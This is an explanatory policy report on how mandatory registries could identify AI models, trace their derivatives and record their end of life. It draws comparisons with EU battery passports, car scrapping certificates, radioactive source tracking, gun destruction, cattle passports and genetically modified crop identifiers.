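# Mandatory Registries for AI Models: Identity, Lineage and End of Life

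## What a model registry is and what it would have to follow

A mandatory registry is an official list of a certain kind of thing, and anyone who wants to sell, use or own that thing must by law report it to a public authority. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces registries to early states that mapped plots of land and imposed fixed surnames so that officials knew whom to tax. The Qin dynasty in China began imposing surnames in the fourth century BCE. Modern states require registration for products too. In the United States, car owners register with a motor vehicle department, makers of medical devices with the Food and Drug Administration, pesticide makers with the Environmental Protection Agency, and companies that offer securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

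An AI model registry applies that duty to AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) calls for governments to set one up for the most capable models, and describes it as a central database to which developers must report before they release a model to the public. A lifecycle registry also gives each item an identifier and records what happens to it until its end. The European Union's product passports are based on the same idea for physical goods.

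Whether the method carries over to AI models depends on whether an authority can identify a model, link its descendants to it, and truthfully record its end. None of this is very hard with a car, which has one body and one identification number, has no descendants, and is destroyed in a scrapyard where someone can witness it.

### Registration, licences and documentation

A registry requires developers to report a model, whereas a licensing scheme requires them to ask permission. McKernon and colleagues make much the same distinction. A licensing scheme determines who may carry on an activity, takes effect before the product reaches the market, and includes a way to withdraw the product later. Mandatory standards, such as food safety rules, govern how people carry on an activity, and enforcement may come only after release. A registry alone neither restricts who may carry on an activity nor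 governs how they do it. Under Hadfield's proposal, for instance, developers would disclose what they know about a model but would not have to pass any test.

Registration and licensing differ less in practice than on paper. If the law forbids the use of unregistered models, an official who can remove a model's entry can take it off the market, which is much of what licensing does. Professional registers already work this way. Hadfield points out that the state can punish lawyers or doctors who break their profession's standards by taking away the privileges that registration gave them.

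Developers also publish documents about their models that can look a lot like registry entries. The usual form is the model card, a voluntary page on a model's uses, performance and risks. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, tells uploaders in *Building a model card* that cards are optional. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the site and found cards for 67% of them, the shortest only 11 characters long. A registry entry is compulsory and goes first to an official, who may have to keep it confidential.

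Engineers also use the phrase "model registry", often to mean a developer's private database of trained models, used for version control, as the research group Convergence Analysis notes in its 2024 review of AI regulation. The software tool MLflow includes one, which keeps a company's models in one central store, tracks their versions, and links each model to the training run that produced it. A government would want much of the same information, so a state registry could probably draw on records that firms already keep. But the software doesn't require a company to share those records with anyone or prevent it from deleting them.

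### Weights, and who holds them

A model registry would have to follow a set of numbers called weights. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that the model learned in training. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains that training determines the weights' values and therefore how the model behaves. Running the weights takes separate software, called inference code, so anyone who holds both holds the model. Meta released both for its LLaMa model in February 2023, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*.

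A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which people can copy like any other file. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. One with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes and fit on one hard disk. The copy is exact, and nothing in either file shows which came first. Car registries don't have this problem. Pesticide registries are a closer comparison, since one registration can cover a product however many litres the maker sells, but pesticide is used up and model files aren't.

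Running a large model, unlike storing it, takes a great deal of specialised hardware. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests can work. A model small enough to run on a laptop does not have this point of control.

Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download. A company that serves a model through an interface keeps the weights and sends customers only the model's answers. It can monitor what customers do, change the model overnight, or switch it off. Some companies also let customers adapt a model through the interface without releasing the weights. Between these options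 and open release, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, which at least leaves a record of who received them.

Publishing the weights gives up most of this control. According to NTIA, the developer can no longer rescind access or moderate what people do with the model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button". The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still get a copy that somebody else stored or uploaded again. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version.

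Closed models are not always easier to trace than open ones, because their weights can also leave a company's servers by theft or leak, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A registry for the most capable models would also need to give published weights serious attention, because the best downloadable models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

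### Models made from other models

Anyone who has a model's weights can use them to make another model, called a derivative, usually for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

A fine-tune is a model whose weights have been changed by further training on new data, such as legal contracts or text in a minority language. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that its maker trains and users load on top of the base model. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and is useless without them. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. *Model Merging*, a 2026 study of the technique, restricts merging to fine-tunes of the same base, so a merge of this kind has several parents but a common ancestor. A quantised copy stores the same weights as less precise numbers, which makes the files smaller and the model easier to run. It usually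 behaves much like the original, even though the files are quite different.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers without transferring any weights. The developer can collect those answers through an interface, so they don't need the first model's files.

For a registry that exists to trace where a dangerous ability went, it is more useful to count distilled models as derivatives, because a model can acquire abilities from another model's outputs as well as from its weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which documents how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, so sharing the architecture or code is not enough. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* names four relations between a model and its base (adapter, merge, quantised and fine-tune), and distillation is not among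 them. Under either scheme, a model trained only on another's outputs would be recorded as having no parent, which may be fine for a catalogue of files but would suit such a registry poorly.

A single base model can have a large family of descendants. Laufer and colleagues traced the family of Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and found 147 models in five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's base model, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes. A duty to register only base models would have covered one of the 147. The count leaves out any descendants that were never uploaded or whose makers didn't name a parent.

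### The ways a model can end

A washing machine ends when somebody scraps it. With models the word "end" covers at least five events:

- Withdrawal stops further supply.
- Recall also goes after what customers already have, by getting it back or disabling it.
- Retirement is the point at which the developer stops serving the model to some or all users; the weights may still exist.
- Archiving means keeping the weights after retirement, together with whatever it takes to run them.
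- Deletion means destroying the copies that a given holder controls.

The list of definitions in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, includes withdrawal and recall but not retirement, archiving or deletion (European Commission, *Article 3*). Both definitions apply to AI systems, not models. A system is the working product, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and one model can be used in many systems. A firm could therefore withdraw its hiring tool while the same model kept running in a dozen other products.

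Each definition also covers "any measure aiming to" bring about the intended result. Read literally, this means a provider has recalled a system once it takes a step with that aim, even if nothing comes back. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* keeps both wordings. The wording is sensible for a regulator who wants to order action, since nobody can promise that every customer will comply. But an official who copied the term into a registry would be recording an attempt that a later reader could easily mistake for a result.

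An example shows how much the five can differ. Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, sells access to it through an interface, and also publishes the weights. After a year, a tester finds that Heron gives real help with breaking into computer networks, and the company begins to retire it.

| Month | What the company does | Kind of ending | Who can still run Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Stops new sales and takes the files off the hosting site | Withdrawal | Existing customers, the company's staff, anyone with a downloaded copy |
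| February | Cuts off existing customers and asks downloaders to erase their copies | Retirement and attempted recall | The company's staff, anyone who kept a copy |
| June | Stops using Heron in-house and moves the weights to offline storage | Archiving | Anyone who kept a copy; the company too, if it restores the archive |
| December | Destroys the stored weights and every backup | Deletion | Anyone who kept a copy |

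Between February and June, Heron is simultaneously off the market, in use inside the company (perhaps to help train its successor) and running on other people's machines, so no single status fits. In December the company can honestly report that it has deleted Heron, but a registry entry of "deleted" would be false. Other people still have the files, and some have made fine-tunes and quantised copies that carry Heron's weights under other names. An accurate entry would have to record which holder destroyed the copies under its control, and on what date. If the company had never published the weights, nobody would be left in the last column by December, barring a theft or a forgotten backup, and "deleted" would be nearly accurate.

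## How the European Union's product passports follow an item to recycling

The European Union has set up a registry for following products long after they are sold, and large batteries will be the first to enter it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs the registry, which is a central index of product passports. Each passport is a digital record of one product, batch or item, and people open the passport by scanning a code on the product.

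Batteries are a better comparison for AI models than most products are. A worn car battery can have enough capacity left to store power for a building, so a second company can turn it into a new product, much as an outside developer can fine-tune a base model into a new one. EU law has one rule for the battery's record when it is repurposed and another for when it is recycled.

Both rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Battery Regulation. From 18 February 2027, Article 77 requires a passport for each electric-vehicle battery, each battery for light transport such as e-bikes and e-scooters, and each industrial battery with a capacity above 2 kilowatt-hours that a company places on the EU market or puts into service. The requirement does not cover phone batteries, the starter batteries in petrol cars, or car batteries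 that reached the market before that date.

### One battery from factory to recycler

Suppose a carmaker builds a 60 kWh battery and sells it in an electric car in March 2027. Before the sale, the carmaker gives the battery a unique identifier that follows international standards, and marks the battery with a QR code that links to the passport through that identifier.

A battery's passport combines information shared by every battery of that design with information about the individual battery, including data from its use. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027*, the Commission's guidance lists 71 pieces of information for battery passports and marks which are mandatory, optional or applicable only in some circumstances. Some of this information is public. Other parts are open only to the Commission, the bodies that assess whether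 products meet the rules, and market surveillance authorities (the national agencies that check products on sale). Repairers, recyclers and others with a legitimate interest can see details such as how to take the battery apart safely.

The carmaker stores the passport itself or pays another firm to do so, and Article 78 forbids that firm to sell the data. The passport must stay available even if the carmaker goes out of business. The European Commission's *Digital Product Passport* (2026), an FAQ on the wider passport system, explains that companies selling other products must also ensure this by lodging a backup copy with an outside service provider. Finally, the carmaker uploads the battery's identifier to the central registry.

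A driver buys the car and uses it for ten years. Article 77 doesn't require the driver to report anything, and the carmaker remains responsible for keeping the passport accurate, complete and up to date. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the general passport rules don't allow a passport to hold customers' personal data without their explicit consent. So a passport can identify a battery and the company responsible for its record, but it probably won't show who owns the battery. Car registries do track owners, and that information would also be useful in a registry for published model weights.

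In 2037 a storage company buys the battery, which no longer gives the car enough range, and installs it at a solar farm. The Battery Regulation calls this repurposing. The storage company must give the battery a new passport, linked to the old one, and it takes over the duty to keep the record accurate. It also has to upload an identifier to the registry, as the carmaker did.

When the battery becomes waste, the duty to maintain its passport moves again, this time to the producer, an organisation that acts for producers, or a waste company. A recycler then breaks the battery down for its materials. Under Article 77, "A battery passport shall cease to exist after the battery has been recycled."

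### Linking the second life to the first

The scheme's linking rule would carry over to AI models better than its other parts. It applies after preparation for re-use, preparation for repurposing, repurposing itself, and remanufacturing, but not after ordinary repair. The European Parliament and Council define remanufacturing as work that restores at least 90% of the battery's original rated capacity and leaves the condition of the individual cells differing by no more than 3%. Repurposing has no such threshold because it depends on how the battery is used, so a battery that moves from a car to a basement needs a new passport even if none of its cells are replaced.

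The wording also allows a passport to link to several earlier ones. If a company builds a storage unit from the modules of three old car batteries, the unit gets one passport with links to the other three. The company only has to know which batteries it bought, since a reader can trace their earlier history by following the links. A merged AI model would similarly need one record with links to the records of the models it combines.

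Batteries are easier to follow than models in one respect. A car battery reused for storage is still the same object, so once the storage company takes over, the carmaker has nothing left to look after. If somebody fine-tunes a model like the invented Heron, the original keeps running, and the registry has two models to follow and two developers to hold responsible. IBM's Granite 3.1 family would have needed 147 linked entries, none of which would have replaced another.

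The link also works only if the original battery had a passport. A car battery from 2025 has none, so if a company repurposes it in 2030, the new passport will presumably begin with the battery's second life. A registry of AI models would start with a similar gap, probably a far larger one, because developers have already published so many models without registering them.

### What disappears when the battery does

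Ending the passport at recycling is reasonable for a battery. Much of the record is there to help people use, repair or dismantle the battery, and they no longer need that help once it has been recycled. But the record disappears just when it could have shown that the battery was properly recycled. If someone scans an old label in 2050 and finds no passport, they can't tell from that alone whether a recycler processed the battery or a company failed to keep its data online.

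Article 77 doesn't specify what evidence of recycling anyone must produce before the passport ends. Other parts of the Battery Regulation require recyclers to work in facilities that hold a permit and to report to national authorities each year the total amounts of waste batteries they received, waste batteries that went into recycling, and materials they recovered. An inspector could use these totals to spot a recycler whose figures are inconsistent, but not to find out what happened to a particular battery.

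A battery recycled in stages is an even harder case. The definition of repurposing covers parts of a battery as well as whole batteries. If the storage company keeps half the modules and sends the rest to a recycler, Article 77 doesn't make clear whether the original passport should end then or only when the last module is sent for recycling.

The rule would do damage if applied to AI models. If a developer deleted Heron's weights and the registry then erased the model's entry, all fine-tunes registered with Heron as their parent would refer to a missing entry. Officials would lose the record just when they might need to warn the people still running those fine-tunes. A model registry could copy the linking rule, but it would have to keep the entries of models that no longer exist.

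### What the central registry keeps

The registry has its own rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026), dated 16 July 2026. Companies keep the full passports, while the registry stores their identifiers, records who registered them and when, and points to where each one is held.

Companies register a product at the level of the model, the batch or the item. "Model" here means a product design, not an AI model. A batch is a group of units of that design, such as one production run, and an item is a single unit. If two laws require different levels for the same product, the more detailed one applies. Companies register large batteries at item level because each one needs its own passport. An item's entry must also include its batch and model identifiers, where the product has them, so an authority can find the individual batteries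 from a production run with faulty cells. AI weights fit the model level well enough but hardly fit the item level, because nothing distinguishes one copy from another.

Only verified companies can add or change entries. A company can prove its identity with a qualified electronic seal, which is a certified digital signature for organisations. Its verification lasts until its means of identification expires, up to a maximum of three years. After that, the company must prove its identity again before it can register new passports or edit old ones, and the registry updates the status of its passports to match. Heute's *Ganz neue EU-Regeln für Produkte treten in Kraft* (2026) reports that these rules have applied since 6 August 2026. Repairers, remanufacturers and recyclers go through a similar check, but they may act in the registry only where another EU law gives them that role. The time limit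 is useful for a product that may last fifteen years because it regularly shows which entries still have an active company behind them.

When a company closes, merges or sells part of its business, it can transfer its passports to another verified company, which takes over the duties from a stated date. It can do this even if its own verification has lapsed. But the European Commission's regulation doesn't require anyone to accept a transfer, so the entries of a bankrupt firm with no buyer could stay in the registry with nobody able to update them.

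The registry keeps successive versions of an entry. It time-stamps and logs each update, links it to the original registration identifier, and reflects the change in the entry's status. According to the regulation's preamble, national authorities should also be able to change a status, where appropriate, after their own checks. The regulation doesn't list the possible statuses, so it is unclear whether an entry will ever read "repurposed" or "recycled", or will only show whether the registration is valid.

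The registry keeps different kinds of record for different lengths of time:

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Registration data | Ten years from registration, unless EU law sets how long the passport must stay available |
| Log of changes to the data | As long as the registration |
| Logs of administrative actions and data exchanges | Five years |
| Logs of access and sign-ins | Six months |
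| Downloadable proof of registration | 90 days, after which the company can generate another |

It isn't obvious which rule for registration data covers batteries. The Battery Regulation gives no number of years, but it says the passport lasts until the battery is recycled. If that counts as a set period, the registration data will last as long as the battery. If it doesn't, the registry will delete the carmaker's March 2027 entry in March 2037, the year the storage company takes over. The old passport would still exist outside the registry, so the link from the new one could still work, but an official who searched the central index for the old entry wouldn't find it. The Commission can delete the log of changes at the same time, because the regulation requires it to keep the log only as long as the registration lasts.

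Counting ten years from registration suits products that wear out, but somebody could still be running a 2027 AI model, unchanged, in 2037.

### Who checks that an entry is true

When a company submits a passport, software checks that the required fields are present and in the right format, and that the passport is at the right level. Where relevant, the software also compares the passport with what the company entered in the registry, and tests the customs code and the link to the backup copy. If the passport passes every check, the registry issues a permanent registration identifier.

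None of these checks involves looking at the battery, so if the carmaker consistently enters 80 kWh for its 60 kWh battery, the entry will pass. The European Commission acknowledges this limit in the preamble, where it leaves the correctness of the data to market surveillance authorities and says that passing the automatic checks does not prove compliance with product law.

A company can also download a proof of registration, which carries its name, the date, an electronic seal and a hash of the passport. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A business customer can use the hash to confirm that the carmaker registered this exact version of the passport. A matching hash doesn't prove that the information is correct, because the hash will still match if the registered passport gives the wrong capacity.

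What companies enter gets little outside review. According to the European Commission's FAQ, no general rule requires a third party to certify a passport's contents, although the Commission may propose certification for particular data on particular products. Member states set the penalties for companies that fail to keep their passports accurate. Customs will be able to check automatically that an imported product has a valid registration identifier, but this will show only that a passport exists, not that it is accurate. In the FAQ, the Commission expected this check to be ready around 2029. The legal deadline is August 2030, four years after the registry rules took effect.

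For batteries, this is probably good enough. An authority that doubts the stated capacity can buy the battery and measure it. If it finds that a battery poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct the fault, withdraw the battery from sale or recall it. An authority with access to an AI model could also run tests on it. A claim that a model's weights no longer exist would be much harder to test, because deleting a file leaves nothing comparable to the metal that somebody can weigh after a battery is recycled.

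### The registry in October 2026

The Commission launched the registry on 20 July 2026, according to the EU Retail Platform's *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live* (2026), one day after the legal deadline. As of late October, no product has to be in it. The launch did not by itself create a duty to register, as Mondaq's *Key Development In The EU Digital Product Passport* points out. Those duties come from separate laws on each kind of product, and the one for batteries takes effect first. The new toy safety rules apply from August 2030. For textiles, tyres and aluminium, the Commission plans to adopt requirements in 2027 but has not yet decided whether they will include passports.

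The European Commission's *New Digital Product Passport Registry goes live* (August 2026) describes the present stage as a testing phase and gives no figures on use. A count of entries at this stage would mostly show how many companies were trying out the system.

The Battery Regulation gave the Commission until 18 August 2026 to decide who counts as having a legitimate interest in the restricted parts of a battery passport. *EU-høring om tilgang til batteripass* (2026), from the Norwegian environment agency Miljødirektoratet, reports that the rules were still a draft in October, with the consultation due to end on 16 November and adoption planned for the last quarter of 2026. Repairers and recyclers may therefore learn what they are allowed to see only weeks before the first passports appear.

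The technical standards are further along. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1736* (2026) recognised six of the eight planned standards, including one on identifiers and one on storage, archiving and persistence. The last standards came out on 16 September, according to Abrosimov's *Snart må industrien vise frem et eget pass* (2026), an opinion piece in a Norwegian engineering magazine. He argues that companies can no longer blame the rules and that very few are ready. The start date looks firm for now. National Law Review's *October 2026* (2026) describes proposals to reduce reporting under the Battery Regulation but mentions no delay to the passports.

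It will take much longer to learn how well the rules for repurposed and recycled batteries work. Most batteries sold in 2027 will spend years on the road before anyone repurposes or recycles them, and the Commission's first evaluation of the registry rules isn't due until the end of 2032.

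## How other registries handle disposal, disappearance and offspring

Battery passports are so new that few batteries can have gone missing from the records yet. Officials have kept records of cars, radioactive sources and cattle for much longer, so there has been time to find out how often those records correctly show what finally happened to each car, source or animal. Guns add the problem that they can still work after their serial numbers are destroyed, and genetically modified crops, like cattle, produce offspring that somebody has to name.

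### Cars that vanish from the records

A car's record depends on its vehicle identification number, or VIN, a 17-character code that the manufacturer fixes to the vehicle. The first three characters identify the manufacturer, the next six describe the type of vehicle, and the last eight identify the individual car. The VIN stays with the car for life, even if its number plates change when it moves to another country.

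The EU uses a certificate of destruction to close a scrapped car's registration record. The latest law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1738* (2026), applies from 1 September 2028 and replaces rules from 2000 that also relied on certificates. Under the new law, a driver in Lyon whose car is beyond repair must take it to an authorised treatment facility (a scrapyard with a permit) or to a collection point that passes it on to one within two months. The scrapyard gives her a certificate of destruction and sends it electronically to the authorities. The registration office may cancel the car's registration only after that. If she scraps the car in Spain, the Spanish authorities must tell the French ones.

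The scrapyard, not the owner, reports the end of a car's life. This is a good arrangement because the scrapyard needs its permit to stay in business. But the certificate doesn't prove that the car has been destroyed, because the scrapyard issues it when the car arrives. The scrapyard then has 30 days to remove the fluids and other pollutants and 12 months to treat the car, so the registration can close while the car is still standing in the yard.

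The scrapyard must keep electronic records of its work for three years, and national authorities must inspect at least one operator for every ten scrapyards and collection points each year. From September 2029, a shredding company must ask for a copy of the certificate with each car. If there isn't one, the company must report whoever delivered the car and may not shred it until an authority agrees or someone completes the missing steps.

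The law also covers cars that sit in a garage for years. According to its preamble, a car whose status is in doubt counts as having reached the end of its life if an expert finds that it needs repairs and the owner doesn't get a roadworthiness certificate within five years. A model registry could use a similar deadline for models that a developer has stopped serving but hasn't declared retired.

Many cars never reach this system. Before the new law, officials estimated that about 3.4 million vehicles went "missing" each year, roughly a third of all vehicles that leave EU registers. Authorised scrapyards treated about 6.1 million, and traders exported about 1 million as used vehicles. The Brussels Times' *Thousands of scrapped cars in Belgium disappear every year* gives a higher estimate of 3.77 million missing vehicles, or 35%. The Brussels Times' *EU backs stricter rules for car recycling,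 impacting manufacturers and exports* reports that 6.5 million vehicles reach the end of their life each year, but this figure is so close to the scrapyards' total that it probably leaves out most of the missing ones.

The European Union calls vehicles "missing" when their whereabouts are unknown, whether because someone dismantled or exported them illegally or because nobody reported their status properly. For some, the only problem may be poor reporting, but nobody has a reliable breakdown of the causes. Belgium's car recycling organisation, Febelauto, expects 25,000 to 30,000 vehicles to disappear there each year, though its director told The Brussels Times that exact figures are very difficult to collect because the cars aren't traceable.

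Britain, which is outside the EU, has the same problem. In Autocar's *Number plate "wild west" in UK as 750k cars 'disappear' every year*, the chair of the Vehicle Recyclers Association says that between 650,000 and 841,000 vehicles a year are "potentially unaccounted for". He has an interest in publicising a high figure, because legal scrapyards lose business to illegal ones, but he got it through a freedom of information request to the DVLA, which keeps the register. Keepers can already be fined up to £1,000 for not telling the DVLA that they have scrapped a car, but a duty to report evidently isn't enough if officials rarely notice when someone ignores it.

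Money probably explains a good deal of this. Illegal dismantlers avoid the cost of handling pollutants, and often taxes, so they can pay owners more than authorised scrapyards can. A study published by the European Commission proposed incentives or penalties to make owners use the certificates. The new law does this in part. Member states must set penalties for owners who fail to deliver their cars, and delivery is free unless an essential part such as the engine is missing or the owner has added other waste to the car. But free delivery won't do much to attract an owner who can sell the car to an illegal dismantler for cash. The preamble mentions financial incentives as a possible addition to free delivery, but the law doesn't require them. Denmark goes further and pays the last owner a premium for certified scrapping.

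The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2023) forecasts that the Commission's proposed reform would bring up to 3.8 million additional vehicles to proper treatment in the EU. That is more than the estimated number of missing vehicles, presumably because it includes worn-out cars that traders would otherwise have exported. Lawmakers later changed the proposal, so the forecast does not describe the final law. The Commission has until the end of 2035 to report on how far the law has solved the problem.

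Exported cars will remain the hardest to track. From September 2031, exporters must give customs the VIN and confirm that the car is roadworthy. Once the computer systems are connected, customs will check the car's status automatically and the country of last registration will record that it has left. The register will then show why the car is gone, but no European official will track it to a scrapyard abroad. In EEB's *New EU law makes cars more circular, but industry pressure wins out*, two environmental groups complain that carmakers bear no responsibility for used vehicles once they leave the EU.

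Temporary deregistration is another gap. Where national rules allow it, an owner can take a car off the register without scrapping it, and officials may never find out what happened to it. The new law sets no maximum length for these deregistrations but calls for the Commission to examine whether one is needed. Lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on 2 December 2026 to revise the separate rules on registration and inspection, according to the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026).

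A car at the end of its life takes up a parking space, and somebody will pay for the metal, so its owner has a reason to get rid of it, though not always through the right scrapyard. By contrast, a company that has finished with an AI model's weights can leave them on a disk for years at almost no cost, and gets nothing for deleting them.

### Radioactive sources, where both sides report

The United States tracks its most dangerous radioactive sources much more closely than any country tracks cars. A sealed source is radioactive material in a closed capsule, which hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to find cracks in welds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the National Source Tracking System, which covers sealed sources in the top two of five international danger categories. An unshielded source in category 1, the most dangerous, can kill someone who stays near it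 for a few minutes to an hour.

The final rule in the Federal Register (2006) requires manufacturers to give each nationally tracked source a unique serial number, and requires licensees, the organisations with permission to hold the material, to report when they manufacture, transfer, receive, disassemble or dispose of a source. The current rule, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, lists the same five events. States can have their own versions. Iowa's (Iowa Legislature, 2025) gives licensees until the close of the next business day to report, and requires disposal reports to include the waste manifest number, the container, the date and the method.

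Suppose a clinic in Des Moines sends an old cobalt source to a waste company. The clinic reports a transfer and the company reports a receipt, both with the same serial number. When the company buries the source, it reports the disposal. The clinic can't, because NRC's *Alternate Methods of Reporting* reserves the disposal form for licensees authorised to carry out final disposal. If the company never reports the receipt, the source has left one inventory without entering another, and an official knows which serial number to ask about. According to the NRC's summary of the rule, licensees must also compare the system's records with their actual inventory once a year.

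That yearly count would reveal a source that had vanished from a cupboard without any transaction. EU car owners have no such duty, and a registry that relies only on reported changes cannot detect an unreported one. A yearly count would also be worth copying for models, with each developer confirming which sets of weights it holds and where, including those it no longer serves.

The system took time to start. The 2006 rule set deadlines in November 2007, but the NRC's later summary lists 31 January 2009 as the deadline for licensees to report what they held and begin reporting transactions. Licensees had to register their many existing sources first, because a register of only new ones would have left out most of the danger for years.

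Some radioactive sources reach the end of their life through decay. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Nationally Tracked Sources* describes the tracking system's mission as following material from manufacture through "disposal, decay, or exportation". Cameras for inspecting welds often contain iridium-192, which loses half its radioactivity about every 74 days. A new source of 100 curies, a common size, drops below the category 2 threshold in a little over five months. If its owner loses the paperwork after that, the consequences are less serious than when the source was new. A model's weights don't lose their abilities with age, although better models may make them less interesting to misuse.

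Auditors have found that a fake company can get a licence and that the tracking system can miss small purchases that add up to a larger quantity. In *Nuclear Security* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, described a test of the licensing system. Its investigators set up fake companies and applied for licences to buy a category 3 radioactive source, one level below those in the tracking system. Two attempts failed, but the third produced a real licence. The investigators altered it and, without buying anything, used it to get commitments from two sellers for sources that together would have reached a category 2 quantity. Neither sale would have appeared in the tracking system, because each source was below the threshold on its own.

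The test shows that accurate tracking records of the largest items can miss a dangerous collection of smaller ones. It doesn't show that the records were false.

The double report would be much less useful for AI models. The clinic no longer has its cobalt source after sending it away, but the company behind the invented model Heron would still have the weights after sending them to a partner. Matching reports from the company and the partner would show only that the partner had received a copy, not how many other copies existed.

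### Guns that are destroyed on paper

United States federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the piece that holds the working parts together, as a firearm in its own right, and this piece carries the serial number. A barrel, trigger or stock usually does not count as a firearm, so a shop can sell one without checking the buyer's background.

Many police departments give guns from buybacks, closed cases and their own old stock to contractors that promise to destroy them. Mike McIntire's New York Times investigation, *The Guns Were Said to Be Destroyed. Instead, They Were Reborn* (2023), found that some contractors destroyed only the frame or receiver and sold the remaining parts as kits. A buyer can make a working gun from a kit by adding a new frame or receiver.

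The contractors could destroy guns for the police for free because they made their money by selling the parts. They then confirmed that they had destroyed the guns, which was legally true. A town that held a buyback to reduce the number of guns in circulation might have supplied nearly all the parts for new ones.

It is hard to measure how many guns come back this way. Congress has barred the federal government from setting up a general gun registry, so there is no central entry to close. The frame is the only part anyone tracks, and the new frame has a different serial number or, if somebody made it at home, perhaps none, so serial numbers can't link the old gun to the new one.

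Paying someone to close a record is therefore not enough. The contractors had a strong incentive to destroy the numbered part and preserve everything else. A model registry could create the same incentive if it identified Heron by one exact file. The company could destroy that file and truthfully report doing so while keeping a quantised copy that works nearly as well. A useful duty to delete would have to cover every copy and version that the company could use to restore or run the model.

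### Cattle passports that name the mother

Cattle registries, unlike car registries, have to deal with offspring. Britain introduced cattle passports in 1996, at the height of the crisis over BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch by eating infected beef. A farmer tags a calf's ears soon after birth and applies for a passport, giving the calf's number, date of birth, breed and sex, and its mother's number. Naming the father is optional.

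The keeper must report a death on the farm within seven days. If the animal goes for slaughter, the slaughterhouse reports the death instead as part of its ordinary work, just as the business that receives a scrapped car reports the scrapping.

The mother's number let officials find the calves of a cow that fell ill. EU rules from 2001 required authorities to trace and destroy the calves of a cow with confirmed BSE if they were born in the two years before her symptoms began, or afterwards. If her symptoms began in March 2003, an official could search for her number in the "mother" field and find a calf born in June 2001, even if two other farmers had owned it since. A calf born in June 2000 fell outside the two years, so it would not have had to be destroyed because of its mother.

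Each record names only one generation, but officials can follow the links further, as they can with battery passports. The BSE rule stopped after one generation, even though the records went further, because officials based the limit on what they knew about the disease. A model registry could likewise let officials decide how far to trace a dangerous ability through a family of fine-tunes.

British BSE cases fell from more than 37,000 in 1992 to almost none, mostly because of the ban on feeding cattle the remains of other animals. The fall therefore doesn't measure how well cattle passports worked. The passports gave officials a list of particular animals to look for.

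Farmers mostly comply because an animal without a passport can't enter the food chain. A farmer who skips registration saves a little work in spring but loses the price of the animal later. The slaughterhouse checks the papers, so this doesn't depend on an inspector visiting the farm. The incentive is weaker when an animal dies in a field, because there is no sale to lose and the farmer has to pay to have the body removed.

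Cattle registries can rely on slaughterhouses to check an animal's papers, but fine-tuned models have no equivalent checkpoint. An unregistered fine-tune runs as well as a registered one, and its maker can use it at home without selling it. Hosting sites or cloud companies could refuse unregistered models, but this would affect only people who needed their services. A model registry would also need to record every parent. Cattle registers can leave out the father because the BSE rule concerned mothers, but a merged model can get a dangerous ability from any of its parents.

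### Crops whose identifier passes to their descendants

Nobody can register every grain of maize individually, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, identifies genetically modified crops by the inserted DNA they inherit. Each identifier refers to an "event", which is one successful insertion of new DNA into a plant. All descendants that carry the insertion share the same identifier.

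The OECD's 2002 guidance sets out a nine-character code for genetically modified plants. Two or three characters stand for the company, five or six for the genetic modification, and the last is a check digit. Monsanto's insect-resistant maize MON810 has the code MON-ØØ81Ø-6, with strokes through the zeros to distinguish them from the letter O. The check digit comes from adding the code's digits to its letters' positions in the alphabet. M, O and N are 13, 15 and 14, which add up to 42, and the digits 8 and 1 bring the total to 51. Adding 5 and 1 gives 6. The check digit catches many typing errors but not two swapped digits, since the sum stays the same.

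Plant breeders can cross two genetically modified lines by ordinary pollination, and the name of the cross joins the parents' codes. A cross between MON810 and NK603, a maize that tolerates a weedkiller, is called MON-ØØ6Ø3-6 × MON-ØØ81Ø-6. SmartStax, a maize with four events, has four codes in its name. Readers can identify the registered events that went into a plant without searching a database, although the name doesn't show the order of the crosses or the ordinary varieties that breeders used along the way.

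Merged models could carry their parents' identifiers in much the same way, but the names would soon become unwieldy. A crop's name gets longer only when the crop gains another event. A model can go through ten rounds of fine-tuning that each change its weights, and it isn't obvious which rounds should add to the name.

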